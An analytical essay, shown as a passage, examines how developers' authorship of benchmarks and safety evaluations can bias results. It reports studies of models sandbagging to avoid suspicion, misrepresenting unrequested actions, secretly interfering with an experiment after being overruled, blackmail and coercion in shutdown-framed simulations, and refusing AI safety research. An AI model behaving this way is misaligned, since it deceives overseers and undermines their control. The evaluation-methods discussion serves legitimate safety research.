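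GPT-5 also had obvious room for improvement, since more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI's researchers eliminated the squares with a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them. In a separate experiment, this prompt and other changes to the harness raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points. The researchers left this result out of the main ranking, although including it would have narrowed Claude's lead.

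GPT-5's loss to Claude on GDPval only rules out an author advantage large enough to overcome Claude's lead. OpenAI may still have had a smaller advantage, and GPT-5 might have lost by more on a similar benchmark from another company.

OpenAI also released an automatic grader built on GPT-5, since few outsiders can afford thousands of hours of expert time. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The gap was larger for work by OpenAI's stronger models, a difference that Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' known tendency to prefer their own answers. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the grader was too generous to those models or too harsh. In either case, results from the grader alone would be least certain for OpenAI's own models.

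### Who has led GDPval since

In December 2025, TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* said that one way to win is to "create a benchmark on which your own model excels". It gave OpenAI's GDPval and Google DeepMind's FACTS as examples, and said the companies' models "expectedly" led on both. OpenAI led on GDPval by then because it had just released GPT-5.2, but it had not led when the benchmark came out three months earlier.

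OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied the human experts 70.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 83.0%. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, supposedly stronger than GPT-5.5, scored only 82.3%, so a lead of a few points may not mean much.

Artificial Analysis, an outside company, has run the same tasks since early 2026. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models work on the 220 public tasks with the same harness, and model judges compare their outputs with one another instead of with a human expert's. The comparisons produce ratings like those on Chatbot Arena. The table combines an early report, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, with the company's post of 5 February 2026, its later post *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), and copies of the leaderboard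 from March, April and June. The company has changed the judges and the scale since then, so ratings from different dates are not comparable.

| Date | Leader in the outside run | Its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
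| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |

OpenAI took the lead, and an outside tester using different judges also ranked it first. It then lost the lead, regained it and lost it again. The late 2026 list includes models released in November, and none of its top 15 entries is from OpenAI. Nine are from Anthropic, though several of those are the same model at different effort levels. The top three are practically level. Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A nine-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons.

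Self-preference among the judges probably doesn't explain OpenAI's absence. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names and draws each judge from a panel of three, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude could gain from having an Anthropic model on the panel, but OpenAI's models could gain in the same way. Meta and Kimi are close to first place without a model of their own on the panel.

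The harness may matter more. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A model that stops sooner costs less to run but may produce less polished slides. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra state of the art in professional work when it announced the model, but it could have based that claim on other tests or a different harness.

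OpenAI's rise from second place in September 2025 to first in December could reflect an author advantage that took three months to develop. OpenAI holds 1,100 unpublished tasks and the experts' written reasons for their grades, while rivals have only the 220 public tasks. A company could train on such material or use it to learn what experts dislike. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the tasks, but nobody outside the company can check.

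The same rise would occur without any advantage. The most recently released strong model tends to lead the outside run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook the larger Claude model released less than two weeks earlier. A company that releases a good model every few months will often rank first on any benchmark, including its own.

A better check is to compare a model's rank on its maker's benchmark with its rank on similar tests by other people. For GPT-5.2, the evidence is mixed. TechTalks reports that it led on OpenAI's GDPval but was behind Gemini 3 Pro on two independent indexes that combine many benchmarks. It also led on two tests that OpenAI didn't write, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the science questions of GPQA. The indexes are a poor match for GDPval because they cover much more than office work. Someone would need to compare the two companies' progress on GDPval with their progress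 on another test of professional work over the same months.

Some GDPval scores published outside OpenAI are also less independent than they appear. Epoch AI shows GDPval scores on its website, but it takes them from the public GDPval leaderboard, so a match between the two confirms only that Epoch AI copied the scores correctly. Artificial Analysis reran the benchmark, but it used OpenAI's choice of tasks, so its rerun checks only how OpenAI ran and graded the models.

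In OpenAI's own results table, the standard GPT-5.5 scores 84.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI created, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%. OpenAI keeps first place in the table only with the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 90.1%.

### A finished product against bare models

OpenAI's medical benchmarks had the opposite result at launch. On HealthBench, o3 scored 59.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52, according to *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Overall* on Wizwand, a site that collects published scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades, and that they matched about as often as different physicians' grades matched each other.

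That check is useful but cannot rule out favouritism. A grader could match physicians on most answers and still score related models slightly too high. GDPval's automatic grader also came close to the human level of agreement on average, and its weakness appeared only when OpenAI's researchers separated the results by company.

The advantage of writing a rubric does not last long. Other developers can evidently fit a model to HealthBench's criteria for a good answer once they know them. In the same collection of scores, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters reaches 59.5 with the help of rubrics, nearly level with o3, while an ordinary Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scores 50.

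OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks from clinicians' work. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product, beat all other models. It also beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access and worked on cases in their own specialty. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists the scores.

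| System | What OpenAI tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 inside a medical product | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model alone | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model alone | 43.8 |

The winning product scores 12 points higher than Claude, but GPT-5.4 scores 10.9 points higher in the product than it does alone. GPT-5.4 alone leads Claude by 1.1 points. If scores on individual cases typically vary by 30 points, each model's average has a standard error of 1.3, so this lead could easily be chance. It is also smaller than the four points by which GPT-5, used as the judge, inflated its own score on the original HealthBench in the study by Pombal and colleagues. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.4 as the judge when it runs HealthBench Professional.

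The product's score can still be correct, and a hospital choosing software may want to know that ChatGPT for Clinicians beats a Claude model on its own. But the comparison cannot show that OpenAI has the best medical product, because it included no other company's medical product.

One later entrant, MDIA, has overtaken ChatGPT for Clinicians. In May 2026 Wizwand listed three versions of MDIA, with scores of 57.8, 61.7 and 62.7 in order of version number. The first is below ChatGPT for Clinicians and the other two are above it. All three answered the same 525 cases, so part of the rise may come from tuning on the test, which outsiders can do on a public benchmark as easily as its author can.

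Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated cases that the company built from difficult ones published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system asks questions and orders tests step by step to reach a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) reports that it was right on about 80% of the cases, compared with 20% for generalist physicians.

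That margin is over physicians, so it doesn't show whether MAI-DxO is better than another company's AI. The paper also included results for other AI systems. MAI-DxO is a program that directs a language model to play several doctors with different roles, and in the main experiment that model was OpenAI's o3. Without this direction, o3 made the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases. A more expensive configuration of MAI-DxO reached 85.5%.

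Microsoft's MAI-DxO therefore improved accuracy by between one and seven percentage points over the best bare model, while its lead over physicians was about 60 points. Its stronger advantage was cost, since at 80% accuracy it spent about 70% less on tests than o3 alone. As in the ChatGPT for Clinicians comparison, the rivals were bare models, not finished diagnostic systems.

The physicians were at a disadvantage too, because they could not use search engines or consult colleagues as they would in practice. They were also generalists facing cases that a hospital would normally refer to specialists. It seems fair to conclude that MAI-DxO does much better than a generalist under the test conditions, and that its lead over competing AI systems is small or unmeasured.

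### FrontierMath, written by one organisation and paid for by another

A company can also gain from a benchmark it did not write. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and can see the solutions to all but 50. It also had a say in when Epoch AI could disclose this arrangement. Epoch AI later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to inform the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

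*The Benchmark Trap*, which treats the case as a scandal, goes too far in arguing that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The late disclosure was unfair to the contributors and left readers of the o3 announcement without a fact they needed, but it did not change any score. OpenAI's access may have done so, and the 50 held-out problems can partly show whether it did.

If a model had learned the solutions that OpenAI could see, it should do better on those 250 problems than on the 50 held-out ones. But 50 problems are too few to reliably detect a small advantage. For a model that solves about half of the problems, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 7.7 points, so it would have to reach about 15 points before anyone could confidently attribute it to something other than luck.

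OpenAI's reported lead on FrontierMath is smaller than that. On the three easier tiers, OpenAI reports 51.7% for GPT-5.5 and 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a lead of 7.9 points. A holdout of 50 could therefore expose wholesale memorisation but might miss an advantage as large as the whole lead. The test is more sensitive if researchers pool several models, or compare the gap between the two groups of problems for OpenAI's models with the same gap for a rival's.

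Access to the problems can also help a developer that doesn't train on them. OpenAI's verbal promise covered only training. A developer that has read 300 problems still knows which branches of mathematics they cover and what form the answers take, and can choose its other training data accordingly. *The Benchmark Trap* describes the same suspicion about SWE-bench, that developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test. Held-out problems of the same type would not reveal this, because the model would do better on them too.

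OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored about 25%. In the first independent check, the following April, Epoch AI tested the public version of the model, which scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different set of problems, and the public model was not the same as the one in the announcement. Any of these differences could produce the gap without leaked solutions, and developers control such choices on anyone's benchmark.

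The dispute over FrontierMath now matters less for the strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Regardless of who funded the benchmark, too few problems remain unsolved to distinguish that model from a similarly strong competitor.

### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

A company with no influence over any benchmark can still choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 benchmarks, and each wins ten by chance. Each developer can publish correct numbers for only the ten benchmarks its model won.

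*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) presents Benchmarking-Cultures-25, a dataset of the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 were mentioned in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appears in fewer than half of the releases that mention any benchmark.

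This makes it hard to compare two companies by reading what they publish. However, an announcement may include rivals' results, so the share of benchmarks with scores for only one company's models may be lower than 63.2%. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 includes Claude and Gemini on GDPval, but only OpenAI's own models on Expert-SWE, an internal programming benchmark. GPT-5.5 ranks first on Expert-SWE with 73.1%, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but readers can't tell from the table whether Claude would have beaten both.

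The fragmentation isn't proof of cherry-picking either, because some developers make models for images or audio and need different tests, and old benchmarks stop being useful when every model scores close to 100%. However, Baack and colleagues found that companies present the same benchmark in different ways. Companies describe LiveCodeBench as a test of programming in only 53.7% of the announcements that use it. In others, they list it under reasoning or "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

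Thirty-six of the 231 benchmarks were created wholly or partly by a developer that tested its own model on them. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created. The seven benchmarks in the table at the start are a small part of what large companies produce. The inclusion rule also favours the more open ones, because it requires scores for at least two rivals.

Baack and colleagues also write that developers increasingly highlight their own benchmarks. Their evidence is that 52.8% of the 36 date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the dataset. But they collected announcements from only one year, which they acknowledge rules out studying longer trends. Companies may always have promoted their newest benchmarks and stopped promoting them a year later. Announcements from 2023 and 2024 would show whether they did.

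The dataset does not record which model came first on any benchmark, so it cannot be used to count how often companies' own models won on the 36 benchmarks. Someone could add the rankings from the original announcements and papers. For benchmarks like Expert-SWE, there would be no rankings to add until the company allowed a competitor's model to be tested.

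## Safety evaluations written by the developer under test

Developers rely on safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. These decisions are more serious than a customer's choice of model, which a company may distort by announcing only the benchmarks it won. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a biological weapon. Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it has the chance to deceive a user or help a criminal. Developers often write and run both kinds of test on their own models.

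### When a low score is good news

Suppose the developer of an AI model called Alder worries that the model could forge invoices, and promises to add costly safeguards if it succeeds at more than half of 20 forgery tasks. With a single prompt and no tools, Alder succeeds at six. With an image editor and a week of tuning, it would succeed at 13, enough to trigger the safeguards. The developer's engineer would happily do that week of work before a product launch, but here it would get her own product restricted.

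A developer testing its own model for dangerous capabilities gains from weak elicitation, meaning little effort to get the model to show the most it can do. On most benchmarks, authors instead gain by tuning their own system hard, but the error can be just as large in a safety test. A harness adapted to OpenAI's models raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles from 62.7% to 99.9%. If a developer tested for a dangerous skill without adapting the harness to its model, it could report a low score without misstating any number.

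Publishing the highest score from many tries overstates a system's ability. This misleads readers of a product announcement, but in a dangerous-capability test it is the cautious choice, and a score from a single configuration is more suspect.

An outsider's score also has to be read differently on a safety evaluation. If a neutral evaluator scores lower than the developer on a coding benchmark, the developer may have inflated its result. A lower outside score on a dangerous capability proves little, because the outsider may not know how to elicit the model's full capability. A clearly higher outside score suggests that the developer's elicitation was too weak.

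Developers do take precautions. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how it tested the model, Anthropic says it also ran the biological tests on a version trained not to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, a model that refuses a task could get the same score as one that can't do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model had refused or held back.

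A researcher reviewed the 20 transcripts that Sonnet flagged and classified one as possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In that transcript, Mythos Preview found the correct answers to the test data and chose a less accurate submission to avoid looking suspicious. In four other transcripts, it found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted an answer that scored lower. At least one of those honest answers scored zero, so good behaviour can also make a model look less capable.

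This check covers only part of the problem. The researcher would not have seen any transcript that Sonnet wrongly passed. More importantly, reading transcripts cannot show what the model would have achieved with better tools or more tuning.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends, mistakes it saw the model make, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

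No published study has measured how much developers' own tests understate dangerous capabilities. Measuring this would require giving the developer and an outside team the same model, tasks, time and access, then comparing the highest scores each gets.

### How Petri tests behaviour

Anthropic developed Petri, the tool used in the audit of OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour documents. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as one in which the tested model works as an office assistant and finds evidence of fraud in the company's files. An auditor model then plays out the scenario by writing the tested model's instructions, acting as the user, and inventing tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on scales such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), and people read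 the most worrying cases.

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Both scored about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored above 0.4.

Some results were unfavorable to Anthropic. Its older model Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. In a separate experiment on whistleblowing, Claude Opus 4.1 tried to report suspected wrongdoing the most of the seven models, and GPT-5 the least. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current AI systems, partly because they often misunderstand what they see, as when some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy.

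Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a second version of the test that is less dependent on Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every tested model on 181 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed best, with about equal results.

The 1,086 scores carry less information than 1,086 independent scores would, because three judges scored each transcript and both auditors used the same 181 scenarios. A model that happens to handle these scenarios well will benefit in all of its scores.

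### Three judges and one set of scenarios

Using judges from different companies greatly reduces the effect of self-preference. If each judge scored its own company's models 0.04 too low on Petri's scale, where lower is better, averaging three judges would reduce the error to 0.013. The 0.04 figure is roughly how much GPT-5 overrated itself on the medical benchmark HealthBench, converted to Petri's scale. The remaining error would favour Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between them.

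Companies without a judge on the panel, such as xAI, would still be at a disadvantage of 0.013. That hardly matters for misaligned behaviour, where scores in the first version ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. It could matter for deception, where all first-version scores were below about 0.08. xAI's Grok 4 did have a high deception score in the second version, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found a pattern of Grok 4 taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. So biased judging is unlikely to be the main explanation.

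The mixed panel cannot correct for the choice of scenarios or the definitions of good behaviour, which both came mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic also chose the settings, and ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning in the hope of seeing a wider range of behaviour. This may have changed how those models compared with other companies' models.

Anthropic's researchers draft a scenario, try it on a few models and revise it. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. The method resembles that of Alder's engineer, who built a benchmark from invoices Alder had misread. When an old Claude model misbehaves in a scenario, Anthropic also learns what to fix in the next model. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained its models on Petri's scenarios. But it found in one of its published experiments that models would blackmail a user,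 and it later reported substantial progress on that same test. A safety team should fix the failures it finds, but doing so makes the test a weaker measure of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is generally hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

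A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Claude models mention this suspicion more often than other companies' models do, so Petri could overrate them in particular. Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter to make the auditor's behaviour more realistic. These changes cut such remarks by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring. However, Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicion.

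The search for scenarios can also make one model look worse than the rest. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour by models from several companies, including Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. In one scenario, managers at a fictional laboratory have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in eight and GPT-5.5 in seven, always openly.

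Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario by repeatedly adjusting it against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would provoke it, and that their results don't rank the models. The search included an Anthropic model and the judge was GPT-5.5, so there is little sign that they meant to embarrass competitors. A developer that searched only for its competitors' failures could produce a similar chart and publish it as a ranking.

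### When Claude audits Claude

Anthropic's internal audit is larger than the public version of Petri and compares only Claude models. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used about 1,150 scenarios. Anthropic had previously assigned an older model to investigate and judge, partly to avoid self-preference, but Mythos Preview was much better at provoking bad behaviour. The company therefore ran the audit twice, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, and averaged the results.

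Anthropic saw no sign of self-favouring. There was no metric on which Mythos Preview scored significantly worse than an older model in one audit and significantly better in the other. This rules out only a bias strong enough to reverse a significant result. Suppose Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 0.5 points when Opus 4.6 judges and by 1.1 points when Mythos Preview judges. Mythos Preview leads in both cases, so there is no reversal, but the crossed calculation gives a home advantage of (1.1 − 0.5) / 2, or 0.3 points. Anthropic could make this calculation with the scores it already has.

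The company also tested self-preference directly. It asked Claude models to grade transcripts for safety and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced the work. A small Claude model had in fact produced all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured work labelled as Claude's, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured it by less than 0.2 points out of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

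That test detects only favouritism towards a name. Ansari and colleagues found that models still favoured their own medical answers when the names were hidden, so Anthropic's test would have missed most of that bias. The company acknowledges the wider problem in its test of how well models follow its constitution, which Opus 4.6 judged. A model that reasons like the judge may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution.

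Some of Anthropic's test items put its older models at a disadvantage. For one hallucination test, Anthropic chose prompts that tended to make Opus 4.6 invent information, which raised that model's measured hallucination rate. Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 on that test therefore looks larger than it would on ordinary prompts. The behavioural audit included continuations of real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic notes that this may slightly favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose failures it did not use.

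For a few properties, readers can compare Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview with somebody else's.

| Property | On Anthropic's own test | On an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Best of the Claude models | Best of the Claude models on two benchmarks |
| Honesty | Most likely to reject a false premise | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the MASK benchmark |
| General conduct | Better than earlier models on nearly every safety metric | More aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a business simulation |

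The last row is the most striking. Andon Labs, an outside company, had the models run competing vending-machine businesses and told them that the less profitable ones would be shut down. Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Andon tested an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic expects the final one to behave somewhat better. The simulation also covers competition between agents, which Anthropic's tests had barely examined, so the contrast may come from a gap in Anthropic's choice of scenarios rather than from biased scoring.

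Developers sometimes publish unflattering results from their own tests. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its internal audit, but it also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos Preview refused at least part of 18% of requests for help with AI safety research, compared with 12% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's tests can therefore find faults in its own models, though they may still be too lenient overall.

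### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic adapted its automated auditing agents to compare the two companies' models directly and found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own, so Anthropic's models did not win on its own tests.

The ranking of models on OpenAI's test of factual accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. A developer would prefer Claude's behaviour if it mainly wants to prevent falsehoods, but might prefer OpenAI's models if it wants more answers.

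Nobody has published an estimate of the home advantage from this exercise. The companies tested different kinds of behaviour and scored them differently, so the simple formula for exchanged benchmarks would not give a meaningful estimate. The closest measurement is the later audit of the two companies' behaviour documents, in which models broke the other company's rules about four times as often as their own company's. But that audit measured how well models followed each document, and breaking a rule about moralising is much less serious than helping with fraud. No study has measured an author advantage on Petri or similar tests of harmful behaviour.

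### Filters for harmful messages

Safety classifiers are programs that read messages to or from a language model and flag the harmful ones. Their developers define what counts as harmful and often test the classifiers against the same definition.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an outside test from more than 150 safety policies, including company rules, professional guidelines and government regulations. They turned the policies into specific rules, had language models write messages that broke each one, and paired these with harmless messages on the same subject. They then tested 19 classifiers. The table gives results for eight of them, averaged over the 12 parts of the benchmark. F1 balances the harmful messages caught against false alarms.

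| Classifier | Maker | Mean F1 | Lowest F1 on any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | IBM | 76.5 | 63.8 |
| MDJudge 2 | OpenSafetyLab | 74.4 | 56.5 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 72.1 | 55.0 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | Meta | 57.8 | 44.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | Meta | 45.9 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | Google | 24.0 | 1.9 |
| OmniMod API | OpenAI | 16.9 | 0.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | Microsoft | 6.1 | 0.0 |

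A program that flags every message is a useful baseline, with an F1 of about 67 if half of the messages are harmful. Thirteen of the 19 classifiers average less than that. This is partly a weakness of F1, since a filter that blocks everything is useless. The low scores mostly come from classifiers that miss harmful messages, and a company may have accepted those misses to avoid annoying customers with false alarms.

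A low score on POLY-GUARD also doesn't prove that a maker exaggerated its own results. The benchmark includes insider trading, forged legal documents and breaches of privacy law, which a filter for threats and hate speech isn't designed to flag. Some of the drop would come from specialisation, just as Alder does worse on contracts than on invoices.

To measure an author advantage, someone would need to run several makers' classifiers on one another's tests under the same conditions. No published study has done this. *POLY-GUARD* tests 19 classifiers from outside makers, but none from Virtue AI, a company with which two of the paper's researchers are affiliated.

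Classifiers' scores can also depend heavily on familiar test material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on public benchmarks and newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public benchmarks, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new prompts. A Granite Guardian model's score fell by only 6.5 points, so the new prompts were not much harder for every classifier. Qwen3Guard's drop is consistent with overfitting from training on the public test items or very similar ones. The classifiers' makers did not write these benchmarks, so the result cannot measure an advantage from authorship.

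*UniGuard* (2026) measured the effect of adding policies from the training portion of one benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, to the training data of its own classifier. The classifier's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, while its scores on two other benchmarks barely changed. A company that trains a classifier on its own policies and then tests it on the same policies could get a similar gain, and customers who want those policies enforced would benefit from it.

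### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Developers combine capability and behaviour tests to make broader claims about risk. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

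Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on both kinds of evidence. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed. It later claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because Anthropic's own assessment of the models' behaviour did not find it. Weak elicitation could undermine the first claim, and a model that behaves well only in tests could undermine the second. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the report's limitations.

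Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

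The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, but readers of the public report would still have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of the conclusions. The review is best understood as an outside check on Anthropic's reasoning, and it cannot show what different tests would have found.

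If the main reason to believe that the risk is low is that the models aren't capable enough, that conclusion depends on measuring capability well. A developer gains from weak elicitation here, because it makes a model look less capable and therefore safer. METR's own tasks had failed to establish an upper bound on the capability of Mythos 5, one of the models in the report. Limited capability also reassures only temporarily, because developers are working to remove the limits.

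METR has reached similar verdicts on a more specific danger, that models could greatly speed up AI progress by automating research and development. Anthropic's February 2026 report called the catastrophic risk from this very low for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. For Anthropic's August report, METR had access to extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

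## Safeguards for benchmarks and safety evaluations

METR could review the full version of Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic allowed it. Someone building an ordinary benchmark needs far less permission to guard against bias. The table lists the main safeguards in the order an author would use them.

| Stage | Safeguard | Bias it reduces | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
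| Before testing | Register tasks, metric and exclusions | Choices made after seeing scores | Slower projects | Author tests first, registers later |
| During testing | Let rivals configure their own systems | Badly run competitors | Weeks of waiting | Rivals decline |
| During testing | Give equal tuning budgets | More tries for one system | Computing time | Earlier tuning goes uncounted |
| During testing | Blind the graders | Favouritism towards a name | Reformatting answers | Style reveals the system |
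| During testing | Cross the judges | Self-preference | A larger grading bill | All judges apply one tilted rubric |
| During testing | Hold items out | Tuning to the test | Fewer items to develop on | Repeated submissions reveal them |
| Publishing | Mark or leave out the author's own row | Home wins taken at face value | Less publicity | Omission hides a defeat |
| Publishing | Disclose funding and access | Hidden stakes | Awkward questions | A contract forbids it |
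| Publishing | Release outputs for regrading | Favourable metric or grader | Exposes the questions | Author releases a selection |

### A plan with a date on it

To register a comparison, the author writes down the tasks, the metric, the grounds for excluding a result and the margin that will count as a win, and deposits the dated document before running anything. If Alder's engineer had registered her ten tasks and whole-point scoring, she would have had to report Birch's 7–6 win. She could still have made her later changes, but readers would have known that she had departed from her plan.

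The only registered study in the SMOTE audit was also the only one that did not claim a win. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which borrows ideas from physics to shrink language models, also reported a negative result. These two cases are weak evidence of registration's effect, because researchers who register their studies are probably also more willing than most to publish a failure.

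Registration has a long history in clinical trials but is new to machine learning. The compression study describes two attempts to introduce it. In 2020, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference reviewed experimental plans before any results existed. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter template that fixes the research question, data, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set. AI conferences and journals do not require either, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), which also cites evidence that registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers recommend it overall.

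A good plan specifies how large a difference must be to count. *The norm, not the labels* (2026) compares neural networks that estimate stresses in mechanical parts, training each one three times from different random starting points. Under its registered rule, a difference between two networks counts only if it exceeds both 10% and twice its standard error. The second condition would be weak on its own because three runs give a poor estimate of the noise. Two equally good networks would meet it by chance in at least 12% of comparisons, not the usual 5%. The 10% minimum prevents some of these false positives.

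However, one of the registered comparisons reused networks from an initial run earlier the same month, so the researchers may already have known how those networks performed when they wrote the plan.

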